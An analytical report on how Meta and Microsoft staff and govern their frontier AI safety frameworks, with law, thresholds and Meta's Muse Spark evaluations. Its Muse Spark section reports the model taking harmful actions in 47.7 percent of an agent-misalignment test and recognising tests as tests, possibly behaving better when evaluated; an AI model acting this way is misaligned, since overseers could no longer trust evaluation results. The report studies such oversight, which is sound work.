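# Who administers frontier safety frameworks at Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Chinese AI developers

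## What administering a frontier safety framework involves

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess its strongest models for catastrophic risks, such as help with making a biological weapon or carrying out a major cyberattack, and how it will act on the results. Anthropic calls its document a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Microsoft a Frontier Governance Framework. Most of these documents use conditional rules, a structure that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large American developers, calls "if-then" in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. If tests show that a model has reached a certain level of capability or risk, known as the risk threshold, the developer must add safeguards or stop.

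The people who administer a frontier safety framework choose the tests, run them, interpret the scores, and at some point tell a product team whether it may launch. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are known for having visible staff for this work, in some cases a preparedness unit, which is a standing team whose main job is to assess the company's models for catastrophic risk. Outsiders know much less about who does the work at Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the leading Chinese developers.

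### From the Seoul commitments to published frameworks

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with a trial version later that year. The practice spread after the AI summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and one Chinese developer, Zhipu, had agreed to a set of voluntary promises. Each company promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France.

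The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), preserved in AGORA's copy, has eight numbered paragraphs. Five cover the risk work: assess models, set thresholds, plan safeguards, decide in advance what to do when a model crosses a threshold, and keep investing in all of this. In the extreme case, the companies promise not to develop or deploy a model at all. In paragraph VI, which covers staffing, they promise to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". In paragraph VII, they promise to be open with the public about how they carry out paragraphs I to VI, unless disclosure would raise risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit.

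On a plain reading, the signatories must give the public some account of who is responsible and what resources those people have. But the commercial exception is wide, and nobody defined "sufficient".

By December 2025 twelve companies, not including Zhipu, had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea in 2023. METR looked for nine elements. Nine frameworks had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. Seven included a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, without which a low score means little. Meta's and Microsoft's frameworks contained all nine elements. Amazon's lacked only the conditions for halting development, while xAI's lacked those and the commitments on drawing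 out full abilities and on the timing of tests.

All twelve had an element that METR labels "accountability". The label covers intentions to set up internal and external oversight, so a company can qualify by writing down a plan. The label does not show whether a working committee exists to carry out the plan, or who sits on it.

### Six steps and one invented model

Administering a frontier safety framework has six steps: deciding which models it covers, running the tests, rating the risk before safeguards, judging the risk that remains and signing off, checking the people who made those decisions, and publishing. This section illustrates what each step requires with an invented model, Harrier, whose developer has two billion dollars in yearly revenue and plans to launch it in eight weeks.

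**Coverage.** The company used 8 × 10²⁵ computing operations for Harrier's original training run and another 3 × 10²⁵ for later reinforcement learning. California and New York count both phases towards their threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so Harrier is covered at 1.1 × 10²⁶. An employee who counted only the original run would have missed this. The European Union's threshold is lower, at 10²⁵. Anyone with the training logs can easily do the arithmetic, but it is harder to have the authority to declare a model covered when the product team would prefer that it weren't.

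The question also comes up again with every update. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary rulebook, and its relevant part is available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. It lets a company skip much of the process for a "similarly safe or safer" model. To qualify, a model must score no higher than an already assessed model, within negligible margins, and must raise no materially different risk scenario. This route is attractive with eight weeks to go, so it matters a good deal who may approve it.

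**Testing** needs more people than any other step. The assessment staff, meaning whoever designs, runs and interprets the required tests, start with threat models, which are plausible ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe. From these they build question sets, hacking exercises, or trials in which novices attempt a task with and without the model's help. Under the EU chapter, evaluation teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question, and the sample qualifications include a doctorate or three years of directly relevant work. Teams should also have the model version with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for repeat runs, and engineers who can find bugs. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most risks, which is half the time Harrier's maker has left.

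Suppose Harrier scores 40 percent on a set of biology questions. An engineer reads the transcripts and notices that it refused to answer a third of the questions. The team repeats the test on a version without refusal training, and the score rises to 60 percent. A company with nobody free to read the transcripts would have recorded 40 percent.

Next, somebody has to turn 60 percent into a pre-mitigation rating, which is the level of risk assuming the model has no safeguards. Microsoft's framework, in the passages METR reproduces, has four levels. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, "medium" means some assistance to an expert with a doctorate who is working on a known threat. "High" includes meaningful help to a person with, say, a science degree. Test scores can't determine which of these describes Harrier. The biologist on the team thinks the help is meaningful, but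 the engineering lead disagrees.

METR notes that xAI and Magic, a coding start-up, lean more heavily on numerical benchmarks. This makes the rating mechanical but leaves the judgement to whoever picked the benchmark and the cut-off. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that such decisions, including what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, shape a model's safety profile, and that no rule compels companies to disclose them as decisions. The person who gives the rating therefore needs expertise in the particular risk and enough independence that a superior cannot quietly change "high" to "medium"; at the company that makes Harrier, the biologist's judgement prevails.

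Engineers now train Harrier to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around it, and testers try to get past these safeguards. Frameworks usually set a separate threshold for the risk that remains, called residual risk. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this threshold from the capability threshold that triggered the extra work.

A model's assessed risk depends heavily on the baseline. A company can compare the model with a fixed point in the past, as OpenAI does when its "high" threshold for biology measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. Or it can ask what the model adds to the tools people have today. If a rival's downloadable model already gives most of the same assistance, Harrier looks dangerous by the first method but harmless by the second. The Forum concedes that the second method can produce "risk creep", since each release raises the baseline for the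 next one, but adds that a fixed baseline could hold a careful developer back while less careful ones proceed. It treats the choice as an open question, which in practice a handful of people at each company answer model by model.

The next step is sign-off, the formal decision by a named person or body that the model may be released. Sign-off takes little work, but whoever signs needs the authority to delay the launch and must understand the evidence well enough to know when to do so.

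**Checking.** Many banks and industrial firms divide risk work into three lines of defence: those who build, those who oversee the builders, and those who audit both. Some also appoint risk owners, each responsible for monitoring and reducing one risk. An auditor at Harrier's maker might discover that the testers attacked an older filter than the one the company is about to ship. The auditor needs the logs to find this out, and needs to report to the board or another body that does not answer to the head of product for the finding to have any effect.

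**Publishing.** Finally, the company publishes a safety report, which some developers call a model card, service card or preparedness report. It gives the test results and the company's reasons for releasing the model. Lawyers and assessment staff decide what to leave out. Harrier's report gives the "high" rating, lists the safeguards and mentions an outside tester. It omits the biology questions, for good reason. It also omits the disagreement over the rating and the fact that three people did most of the biology work, though the reason for these omissions is less obvious.

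The way OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind handle these steps provides a rough basis for comparison. Under OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models, and in 2025 the company also had a Preparedness team. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave a Responsible Scaling Officer a share in the final decision, and a Frontier Red Team worked on the tests. Google DeepMind relied more on internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council. Whether a post exists and what its holder can stop matter more for a comparison than who holds it, because people change posts and companies reorganise them.

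### What the law requires companies to disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. These developers must publish a framework and comply with it. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists ten matters that the framework must describe. Nine cover subjects such as standards, thresholds, safeguards and security. The other is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes", which is all that California requires a framework to contain about responsibility. None of the ten concerns resources.

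The company must also publish a report with each new model that summarises its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and other steps it took under the framework. It may redact trade secrets. It also sends confidential summaries of its assessments of models in internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

SB 53's whistleblower protections apply to a "covered employee", whom the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That is close to a legal definition of assessment staff. A company has to know who these employees are to respect their rights, but it does not have to disclose how many it has. The analysis also says that legislators dropped a requirement for independent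 audits starting in 2030 and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The removal of contractors matters wherever a company hires outsiders to run its tests.

The law requires a company to comply with its own framework and forbids it from misleading the public about its compliance. A precise statement of who approves a release therefore creates a legal obligation that a vague one mostly avoids, so lawyers will presumably prefer vague wording.

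New York came closer to requiring a named person. The original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, required developers to designate senior compliance personnel, commission an annual outside audit, and withhold any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An amendment in March 2026 removed all three requirements, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and repeats California's ten items almost word for word, though a framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles them.

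The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires a large developer to give the state the names of a first, second and third point of contact. These people answer inquiries from officials but don't need to have any role in testing or approvals, so a company could list three lawyers. The regulator will be a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which will publish a list of the developers without their contacts. The office may consider further reporting or publication requirements, so regulations could still require developers to provide information about staffing. In March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, and an override would affect both acts.

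The European text goes much further into organisation. Commitment 8 of the Code's Safety and Security Chapter requires companies to define responsibilities for managing risk at every level, and it distinguishes four:

- oversight, which a board committee or another independent body can hold;
- ownership, for the executives who run research or products, and the managers below them;
- support and monitoring, for an executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run the business that creates the risk;
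- assurance, for an internal audit function or its equivalent, with outside help where appropriate.

A company that adopts this arrangement, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have defined its responsibilities properly. It can choose another arrangement, but then has to defend it. The ban on combining monitoring with product work addresses the problem in Harrier's case, where people working toward a launch put pressure on the rating. Commitment 8 also requires people, money, information and computing power appropriate to the risk.

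The company must describe in its framework how it has allocated responsibility, and the EU's AI Office receives the framework unredacted. The report on each model must explain how the company decided to proceed and what access and other resources its internal evaluation teams had. Companies publish only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information from these summaries.

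Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from companies, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. How much the Office will expect on staffing is only now becoming clear. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis with a checklist for companies, appeared on 28 October, more than fifteen months after the Code. It focuses on how responsibilities are defined, which it identifies as the area most in need of clarification.

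The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories to the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. Meta is not listed and must show by other means that it complies with the underlying AI Act. No leading Chinese developer is listed either. On paper, these developers' main obligations come from China's state filing rules and domestic industry pledges.

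Meta and xAI joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI in a White House pact, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, in September 2026. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the pact centres on internal controls and independent audits and leaves the companies to regulate themselves. Duball does not list Microsoft or Amazon among the signatories.

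None of the three legal texts requires a company to publish the name of anyone who tests a model, rates it or approves its release, and none requires a headcount, even a confidential one. New York's filing must name the three contacts and certain large owners of the company, but these people need not take part in the assessments. The European chapter comes closest to requiring a headcount. It says evaluation teams must have "adequate staffing" and the company must describe their resources to the AI Office, but a company can do this without giving a figure. Anything else the public learns about the staff comes from what each company chooses to publish, job advertisements and the press.

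## Meta: two named officers and a preparedness team inside the lab

Meta has disclosed more about who administers its framework than California requires. Since April 2026, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk have been responsible for administering it, and a preparedness team has signed the safety reports. The team is part of Meta Superintelligence Labs, which builds the models.

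### From a leadership team to two officers

Meta (2025) published version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, a few days before the summit in France where the Seoul promises were due. The framework is vague about who is responsible. Senior decision-makers were to be involved from planning to release through a "centralized review process". Research and product teams would review the residual risk, with reviewers from other disciplines "as needed", and "a leadership team" would then approve the model, ask for more tests or demand more safeguards. According to a footnote, "senior-level decision-makers" approve the final judgement on uplift, meaning how much a model improves someone's ability to carry out an attack. Meta gave no job titles, so outsiders couldn't tell whether these were three groups or one, or whether any of their members also ran AI development.

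Version 2, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dates from 7 April 2026. It keeps the sentence about centralized review almost unchanged, but now puts two officers in charge of the process. The Chief AI Officer oversees all of it and supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk, who carries it out, from the risk assessments to the published reports.

Meta rewrote its risk thresholds at the same time, which gave the officers more to decide. Both versions have three levels. In version 1.1, a model was rated critical if it would "uniquely enable" an attack scenario that Meta thought could be enough to cause a catastrophe, and Meta would stop developing it if safeguards could not reduce the risk. A model was rated high if it gave significant help with such a scenario without enabling it, and the instruction was "Do not release". In version 2, a model is rated high if deploying it could "substantially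 contribute" to a scenario, meaning that it would be a material factor, and the instruction is "Deploy with mitigations". A model is rated critical if continuing to develop it could by itself contribute substantially, or if it would uniquely enable a scenario and no safeguard could contain the risk.

The change is smaller than the new labels suggest, because version 1.1 also required staff to bring a high-risk model down to moderate, after which they could presumably release it. But version 1.1 ruled out releasing a high-risk model by default, whereas version 2 allows it once somebody is satisfied with the safeguards, so release now depends mostly on the judgement of residual risk. METR found that Meta's framework contained all nine common elements, including conditions for halting development, but that finding dates from December 2025 and so concerns the old version. Version 2 still has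 such a condition, as Meta will continue to develop a critical model only after validating safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower.

### Deciding which models to test, and how

Version 2 covers a model that meets either of two criteria. The first is computing power of at least 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which is close to the rule in California and New York. The second is a judgement about the model's abilities in three risk areas: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI. A model qualifies if it is "reasonably likely" to surpass Meta's existing models or the most advanced models in any of these areas, or to match a model that Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards. Meta doesn't specify who makes this judgement, but it is presumably the director, who is responsible for the whole cycle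 of risk assessment.

Updates need a similar judgement, because someone has to decide whether a change is material, probably while a product team is waiting. "Non-material" changes inherit the risk level of the underlying model, even if they raise its abilities somewhat. Meta has to write a new report only if computing increases substantially, a risk threshold is crossed, or changes materially raise a model's abilities in the three areas.

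Assessment staff compare the model with similar ones, hold workshops to identify attack scenarios, and then test in stages, with no fixed list of tests. In cybersecurity they begin with simple hacking puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved if any of ten attempts works. If the model solves less than 75 percent of the puzzles in every category, they rate it moderate or lower and stop testing. If it reaches 75 percent in any category, they rate it provisionally high, and Meta won't deploy it until they have run harder exercises, such as breaking into a network of several machines with standard defences. This is one of the few points in version 2 where a launch is delayed by a numerical threshold rather than an officer's decision.

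The team would need plenty of time and computing power to follow other provisions. Staff should test a version of the model that does not refuse requests, give it suitable tools, let it work at length, and read the transcripts for failures that are easy to fix. Meta also keeps certain tests from the teams that train the model, so that nobody can train it to do well on them. The document separates builders from testers most clearly here, but it does not name the team responsible for testing.

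The two officers then set the pre-mitigation rating together. They have some freedom over the baseline, which the Frontier Model Forum leaves open. To decide which catastrophes the framework covers, Meta asks what people could achieve with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". It added those words in 2026, and they mean that a danger can still count as new when a rival's model already poses it. But an uplift study compares people who have the model with people who don't, and Meta's definition allows the second group to use "existing AI models". A model could therefore look dangerous when compared with a world without AI and nearly harmless in an uplift study. Version 2 has no rule for reconciling the two results.

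### Who can approve a model, and who can object

Meta's framework is inconsistent about who must approve a model. Under section 2.1.3 of version 2, "the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk" asks for more tests, requires more safeguards or approves the model, which would let either officer release a model alone. Under section 2.3, the director manages deployments "with the approval of the Chief AI Officer", which would make the director's own approval insufficient. Section 2.1.3 refers readers to 2.3, so the stricter reading is probably intended. But California requires Meta to follow its own framework, and if the director approved a model while the Chief AI Officer was away, it would be hard to tell whether Meta had complied.

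On either reading, the director has no veto. If the director thinks the safeguards around a new model are too weak and the Chief AI Officer disagrees, the Chief AI Officer can approve the model anyway, because one officer's approval is enough under 2.1.3 and only the Chief AI Officer's approval counts under 2.3. The director could refuse to agree to the pre-mitigation rating, which both officers assign, but version 2 contains no procedure for a disagreement between them.

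Alexandr Wang, the Chief AI Officer, also leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, so he is responsible both for producing competitive models and for deciding whether they are safe enough to release. He must also ensure that the risk director has enough people, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art" risk work, so he sets the budget for checking his own lab's products. The risk director reports to Wang, whereas the EU's Code of Practice, which Meta hasn't signed, recommends keeping risk monitoring separate from product work.

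This arrangement has advantages. The head of a lab can delay a launch or order more training without persuading anyone, and a risk officer elsewhere in the company might struggle to get computing time for tests. The danger is that Wang will want to launch for ordinary commercial reasons and will overrate the evidence on safeguards. Nobody else with a defined role in the release decision is senior enough to object.

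Beyond the two officers, Meta describes a "Lines of Defense" model but doesn't list which teams belong to which line. Every launch in the company has to pass a risk review. An internal governance function periodically examines how Meta manages risk and oversees compliance by product teams, and the board of directors oversees product and regulatory compliance in general. Both could catch a bad decision, but version 2 gives neither a vote on individual models.

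Employees who think Meta has broken its framework will be able to report this confidentially or anonymously under a protocol that was still in development in April 2026. Meta promises to protect them from retaliation. Every report will eventually reach the Chief AI Officer, the Director of Alignment and Risk, and the governance function. This is sensible for most breaches, because the officers are in the best position to correct them. It works badly when the complaint is about one of the officers, and Version 2 has no exception for such reports. Anonymity offers limited protection, because if four people ran a biology test, their superiors could probably guess which of them had complained about it.

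### Muse Spark under the new rules

Meta launched Muse Spark, the model behind its Meta AI assistant, on 8 April 2026, one day after the date on version 2 of the framework. According to Fortune (2026), Meta said it had evaluated the model extensively under the updated framework before deployment, though the safety report is dated 28 April. Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), describes the framework as a "more rigorous" version of the old one. Given these dates, staff must have done most of the testing before Meta published the framework they were applying.

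Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* explains a high rating in unusual detail. Staff used two kinds of test for chemical and biological risks. The first measured dual-use scientific ability, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure, and Muse Spark did substantially better than human experts. The second covered the bottlenecks that hold back real attacks, such as acquiring, producing and delivering a weapon. Muse Spark scored 66.7 percent on bottlenecks for chemical threats, 50 percent on those for biological threats and 92 percent on carrying out an operation.

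Meta's staff concluded that they could not rule out that an unprotected Muse Spark would help attackers, and treated that as enough for a high rating. This was cautious, because one of the open models they tested for comparison, which the report does not identify, did about as well on the bottlenecks, scoring 53.3, 56.3 and 92 percent. A company that measured only what its model added to the tools already available could have argued for a lower rating.

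Engineers then added refusals on dangerous topics, mechanisms to deter people who keep trying, and monitoring of users' behaviour over time. The protected system refused 98 percent of the requests in BioTIER, a set of requests that could support the development of biological weapons. The example criterion in version 2 is 80 percent. Meta put the residual risk at "moderate or lower" and released the model. The staff had concentrated on known kinds of weapon. They postponed a full assessment of the model's potential to help with novel biological weapons until a future deployment triggers it, reasoning that the public could reach Muse Spark only through Meta's own products.

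As an example of what Meta would accept on loss of control, version 2 gives a rate of at most 50 percent on a test called Agent Misalignment. On what appears to be the same test, Muse Spark took harmful actions at a rate of 47.7 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored zero, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51.4 percent. The limit applies only to models that have passed certain checks of ability, and whoever chose it may have had reasons unrelated to Muse Spark. Still, Meta doesn't justify the figure, and it announced the new framework on the same day as Muse Spark, which scored just under the limit. It would help to know who proposed 50 percent and whether that person had seen the score.

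Apollo Research, an outside organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any other model it had examined. A model may behave better than usual when it detects that it is being tested. Meta's staff then found an effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them related to dangerous capabilities or to the launch decision. They deserve credit for publishing Apollo's finding, but Meta itself decided that the finding did not affect the launch.

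### The team that signs, and the officers who disappear from the text

Two teams signed the April report: the Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team and the AI Security Team. They also signed Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a version that reasons for longer, and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026).

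The first team's name covers three jobs. Preparedness staff estimate how dangerous a model is, red teamers attack it, and alignment staff usually work on making it behave as intended. Having them on one team makes it easier to fix problems the tests reveal, but it also means that some of them may be judging safeguards that they or their closest colleagues built. Outside consultants from Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design and SecureBio also helped the lab to model threats, design tests and interpret the results for the biological work on Muse Spark Contemplating.

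The reports became less informative about the decision itself between April and July.

| Model | Date of report | Pre-mitigation finding | Decision-makers in the governance section | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 28 April 2026 | High for chemical and biological | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Summer Yue |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | 3 June 2026 | High for chemical and biological | The same two officers | Nathaniel Li and Summer Yue |
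| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | High for chemical and biological; high not ruled out for cybersecurity | None | Nathaniel Li |

In April, Meta wrote that the two officers were the "key decision-makers" for the risk ratings and had coordinated with the Legal, Policy, Risk and Compliance teams. That review ended with sign-off on the ratings. The passage is less clear about the release, so it is uncertain whether the director can approve a model alone.

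The governance section of the July report is three sentences long. In it, Meta says it developed and evaluated Muse Spark 1.1 consistently with the framework, gives the ratings, and mentions a trial with a small set of external users, but names no officer or team. This release was more consequential than the one in April. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9 percent of the challenges in the Cybench hacking benchmark, up from 65.4 percent, and outside developers could now build their own software on it. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* has the same date as the report, so the company had improved on timing.

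In version 2 Meta promised that its reports would "detail our internal governance processes that recommended the model for deployment". The July paragraph doesn't do this. An editor may have seen no need to repeat the officers' titles, since the July report builds on the April one throughout, or Meta may have left them out as a legal precaution. A reader of the July report has to assume that the same two officers made the decision.

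Even in April, Meta gave titles but not names. Wang is publicly known as Chief AI Officer, but the director is harder to identify. Neither Version 2 nor the governance sections of the three reports name the director. Yue was a contact for the first two reports, and Li was the only contact for the July report. A contact answers questions about a document and need not hold the office. The change from Yue to Li is therefore not evidence that the director changed, or that either has held the post.

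### The models of September and October 2026

Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Wang called it the biggest jump yet in performance, competitive with Claude Fable 5.1 and better than GPT-5.6 Sol at coding. It is unclear whether Meta published a safety report with it. If Wang is right, one was probably due, because version 2 requires a report when hacking abilities rise materially, and coding ability feeds directly into them. Wang is promoting the model while also being one of the two people who rate its risk.

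Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) of version 1.3, but according to Constantin it still planned to publish those of version 1.2. That would create new work for the preparedness team, because anyone who has the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing harmful requests. In April the staff left such attacks out of their assessment because users had no access to the weights. Version 2 of the framework calls for an updated report when a model moves from closed to open release, and the testers must then consider attackers who can retrain it.

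Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that acts for its user, a week after Muse Spark 1.3. According to SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* (2026), Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine that also holds the user's data. This protects users' privacy but has little to do with the catastrophic risks in the framework.

Muse Wonder, a model built for agents, followed in October. Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). This time it released some of the safety evidence at launch, in a model card that covers all three risk areas (Pogorelec, 2026, *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*). The company again could not rule out high chemical and biological risk before safeguards, and again judged the remaining risk moderate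 or lower. It said a full report with additional safety evaluations would be available "soon". Version 2 requires reports "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which gives the officers considerable discretion over when to publish.

### The Virtue AI hires

In June 2026 Meta hired a group from Virtue AI to strengthen its safety staff. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* reported that three of the company's founders, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, were joining Meta Superintelligence Labs with other members of their team. Virtue AI made security tools for companies that use AI, including automated red teaming and filters that work while a model is running. In an internal post, Meta linked the hires to its plans for "increasingly capable agents".

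On 2 October, Gold (2026) reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that Meta was letting go of the employees it had hired from the start-up. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, attributed this to clashing work styles and said that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". He added that Meta Superintelligence Labs remained focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk. "Work styles" could refer to ordinary friction between academics and a company in a hurry, or to a dispute about how much say safety researchers should have.

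The departures are limited evidence about the framework. According to Axios, Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive at the lab, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, the head of Meta's fundamental research group. None of the three was to report directly to Wang or to the Director of Alignment and Risk, so the preparedness team may have lost nobody. Meta did lose expertise in securing agents, and the timing was awkward because Meta released Muse Wonder ten days after Gold's article.

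## Microsoft: executive officers within a company-wide AI governance programme

Microsoft's work on catastrophic risk is part of a responsible-AI programme that reviews thousands of products and features a year. Under the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the "Executive Officers" responsible for that programme "or their delegates" make the final decision on releasing a frontier model. Microsoft has named the programme's leaders elsewhere, but the framework does not identify the people who run the tests or say how many there are.

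The framework dates from February 2025, and Microsoft revised it in February 2026, largely to match new European and American rules. It originally tracked three capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and advanced autonomy. The revision added loss of control and harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to distort people's beliefs or behaviour at scale.

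### Which models Microsoft tests

The framework applies to any model that falls under the frontier rules in laws such as the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Whoever at Microsoft decides that one of these laws covers a model therefore also decides that the framework applies to it.

It also applies when Microsoft substantially fine-tunes its own or another company's model. Fine-tuning is substantial if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the base model. If Microsoft doesn't know that figure for another company's model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

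This rule can give odd results. Suppose engineers fine-tune another company's model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The rule doesn't apply if they know that the base model took 3 × 10²⁵, because the limit is then 10²⁵, but it does apply if they don't know, because the limit falls to 3.3 × 10²⁴. Somebody therefore has to get the training figures from the supplier, or establish that they are unavailable, before the assessment staff can tell whether the model needs assessing.

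Covered models first go through what Microsoft calls a leading indicator assessment. Staff run benchmarks for six general abilities:

- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- reasoning over long texts
- spatial understanding
- autonomy, planning and tool use
- advanced software engineering

They do this during and after the original training run, after the later training that shapes the model's behaviour, and before release. Even with a single benchmark per ability, that makes 24 results before a launch. They repeat the assessment at least every six months, because better tools or further fine-tuning can make an existing model more capable.

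None of these benchmarks tests knowledge of weapons. Microsoft reasons that general ability is currently the most useful early warning of dangerous capabilities, which it plans to test for more directly as the methods improve. This approach saves a lot of work, because a model that is poor at science probably won't help much with a pathogen, so the biologists can focus on the models that might.

Under Microsoft's framework, a model "demonstrating frontier capabilities" goes on to a deeper assessment, but the framework sets no score that defines such capabilities. Someone has to judge from a set of scores whether the model is capable enough to warrant concern. Meta, by contrast, runs harder tests when a model solves 75 percent of the hacking puzzles in any category.

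### Replacing the benchmarks

A footnote in the framework sets three conditions for a benchmark. It must measure an advanced general ability rather than an application such as predicting financial markets, have enough questions to even out random variation in a model's answers, and be hard enough that the best models typically score below 70 percent. The last condition makes sense because a benchmark can't distinguish between strong models once they all score 95 percent. But models improve quickly, so staff have to keep finding new benchmarks.

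Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a reasoning model that the company built from scratch, compares the model with up to seven rivals on eight public benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding. Microsoft's framework doesn't list the benchmarks in its own suite, so the assessment staff may use different ones, but these eight are typical of the kind.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score in the June 2026 comparison | Below 70 percent? |
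|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99.8 | No |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 96.4 | No |
| HMMT February 2026 | Competition mathematics | 95.2 | No |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Competitive programming | 93.5 | No |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 92.8 | No |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 80.8 | No |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Work in a command line | 75.1 | Arguable |
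| SWE-Bench Pro | Harder software engineering | 58.6 | Yes |

Only SWE-Bench Pro clearly qualifies. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75.1 percent and all the other models scored 69 or less, so whether it qualifies depends on how staff read "typically". AIME 2026 and the February 2026 HMMT were already useless for this purpose, though they were only months old. Stronger models have come out since June, so SWE-Bench Pro may now be useless for it too.

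Replacing a benchmark also makes it harder to compare results over time. Suppose a model scores 45 percent on a planning benchmark in January. By July the best models score 78 percent, so staff switch to a harder benchmark, on which the same model, now with better tools, scores 38 percent. To find out whether it has improved, they must also run the January version on the new benchmark, which is possible only if someone kept that version and its settings. They may also need to rerun other companies' models to learn what counts as a frontier score. Doing this for six abilities and every covered model is steady work for several engineers, and the framework doesn't assign it to anyone.

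### From a risk level to a release

The deeper assessment tests for the dangerous capabilities themselves. Staff have to try hard to bring out everything the model can do, for example by fine-tuning it for the dangerous task, connecting it to tools or having several copies work together. Microsoft says the effort should reflect the resources of the attackers in the relevant threat model, which is a demanding standard if those attackers are well funded. For each evaluation, staff record the assumptions, method, results and any doubts about whether the test is valid, all of which could be very useful to an auditor.

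Microsoft also uses outside testers. Internal experts who are independent of the model's development team decide when to involve them, so the developers cannot keep a problematic model from outside testing. The framework doesn't require the same independence of the people who run the internal tests, choose the risk level or write the recommendation to the executives.

The staff then rate the model's pre-mitigation risk as low, medium, high or critical for each capability. Microsoft can release a low or medium model under the ordinary rules of its responsible-AI programme, but a high or critical one needs further review and safeguards, so most disagreements are likely to be about whether a model is medium or high. For advanced autonomy, a medium model can do software tasks that would take a person a few hours but needs help with complicated errors. A high one can do several days' worth of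 general work and correct such errors itself, or do the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert. A model that reliably finishes a full day's work falls between these descriptions, so staff have to decide which rating fits better.

The framework also blurs the distinction between a model and its safeguards in two places. A model is rated low for weapons if it "does not respond" to relevant questions, which might describe a very capable model trained to refuse. Staff may consider "potential system-level mitigations" when deciding whether a model has a dangerous capability and at what level. A team could argue that a model is only medium because a filter will catch the worst requests, and so avoid the further review that a high rating would bring. Thorough testing of the unprotected model should prevent this, but the wording allows it. Staff may also compare the model with tools that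 are already available, including open-weight models. This is a moving baseline, which the Frontier Model Forum associates with "risk creep".

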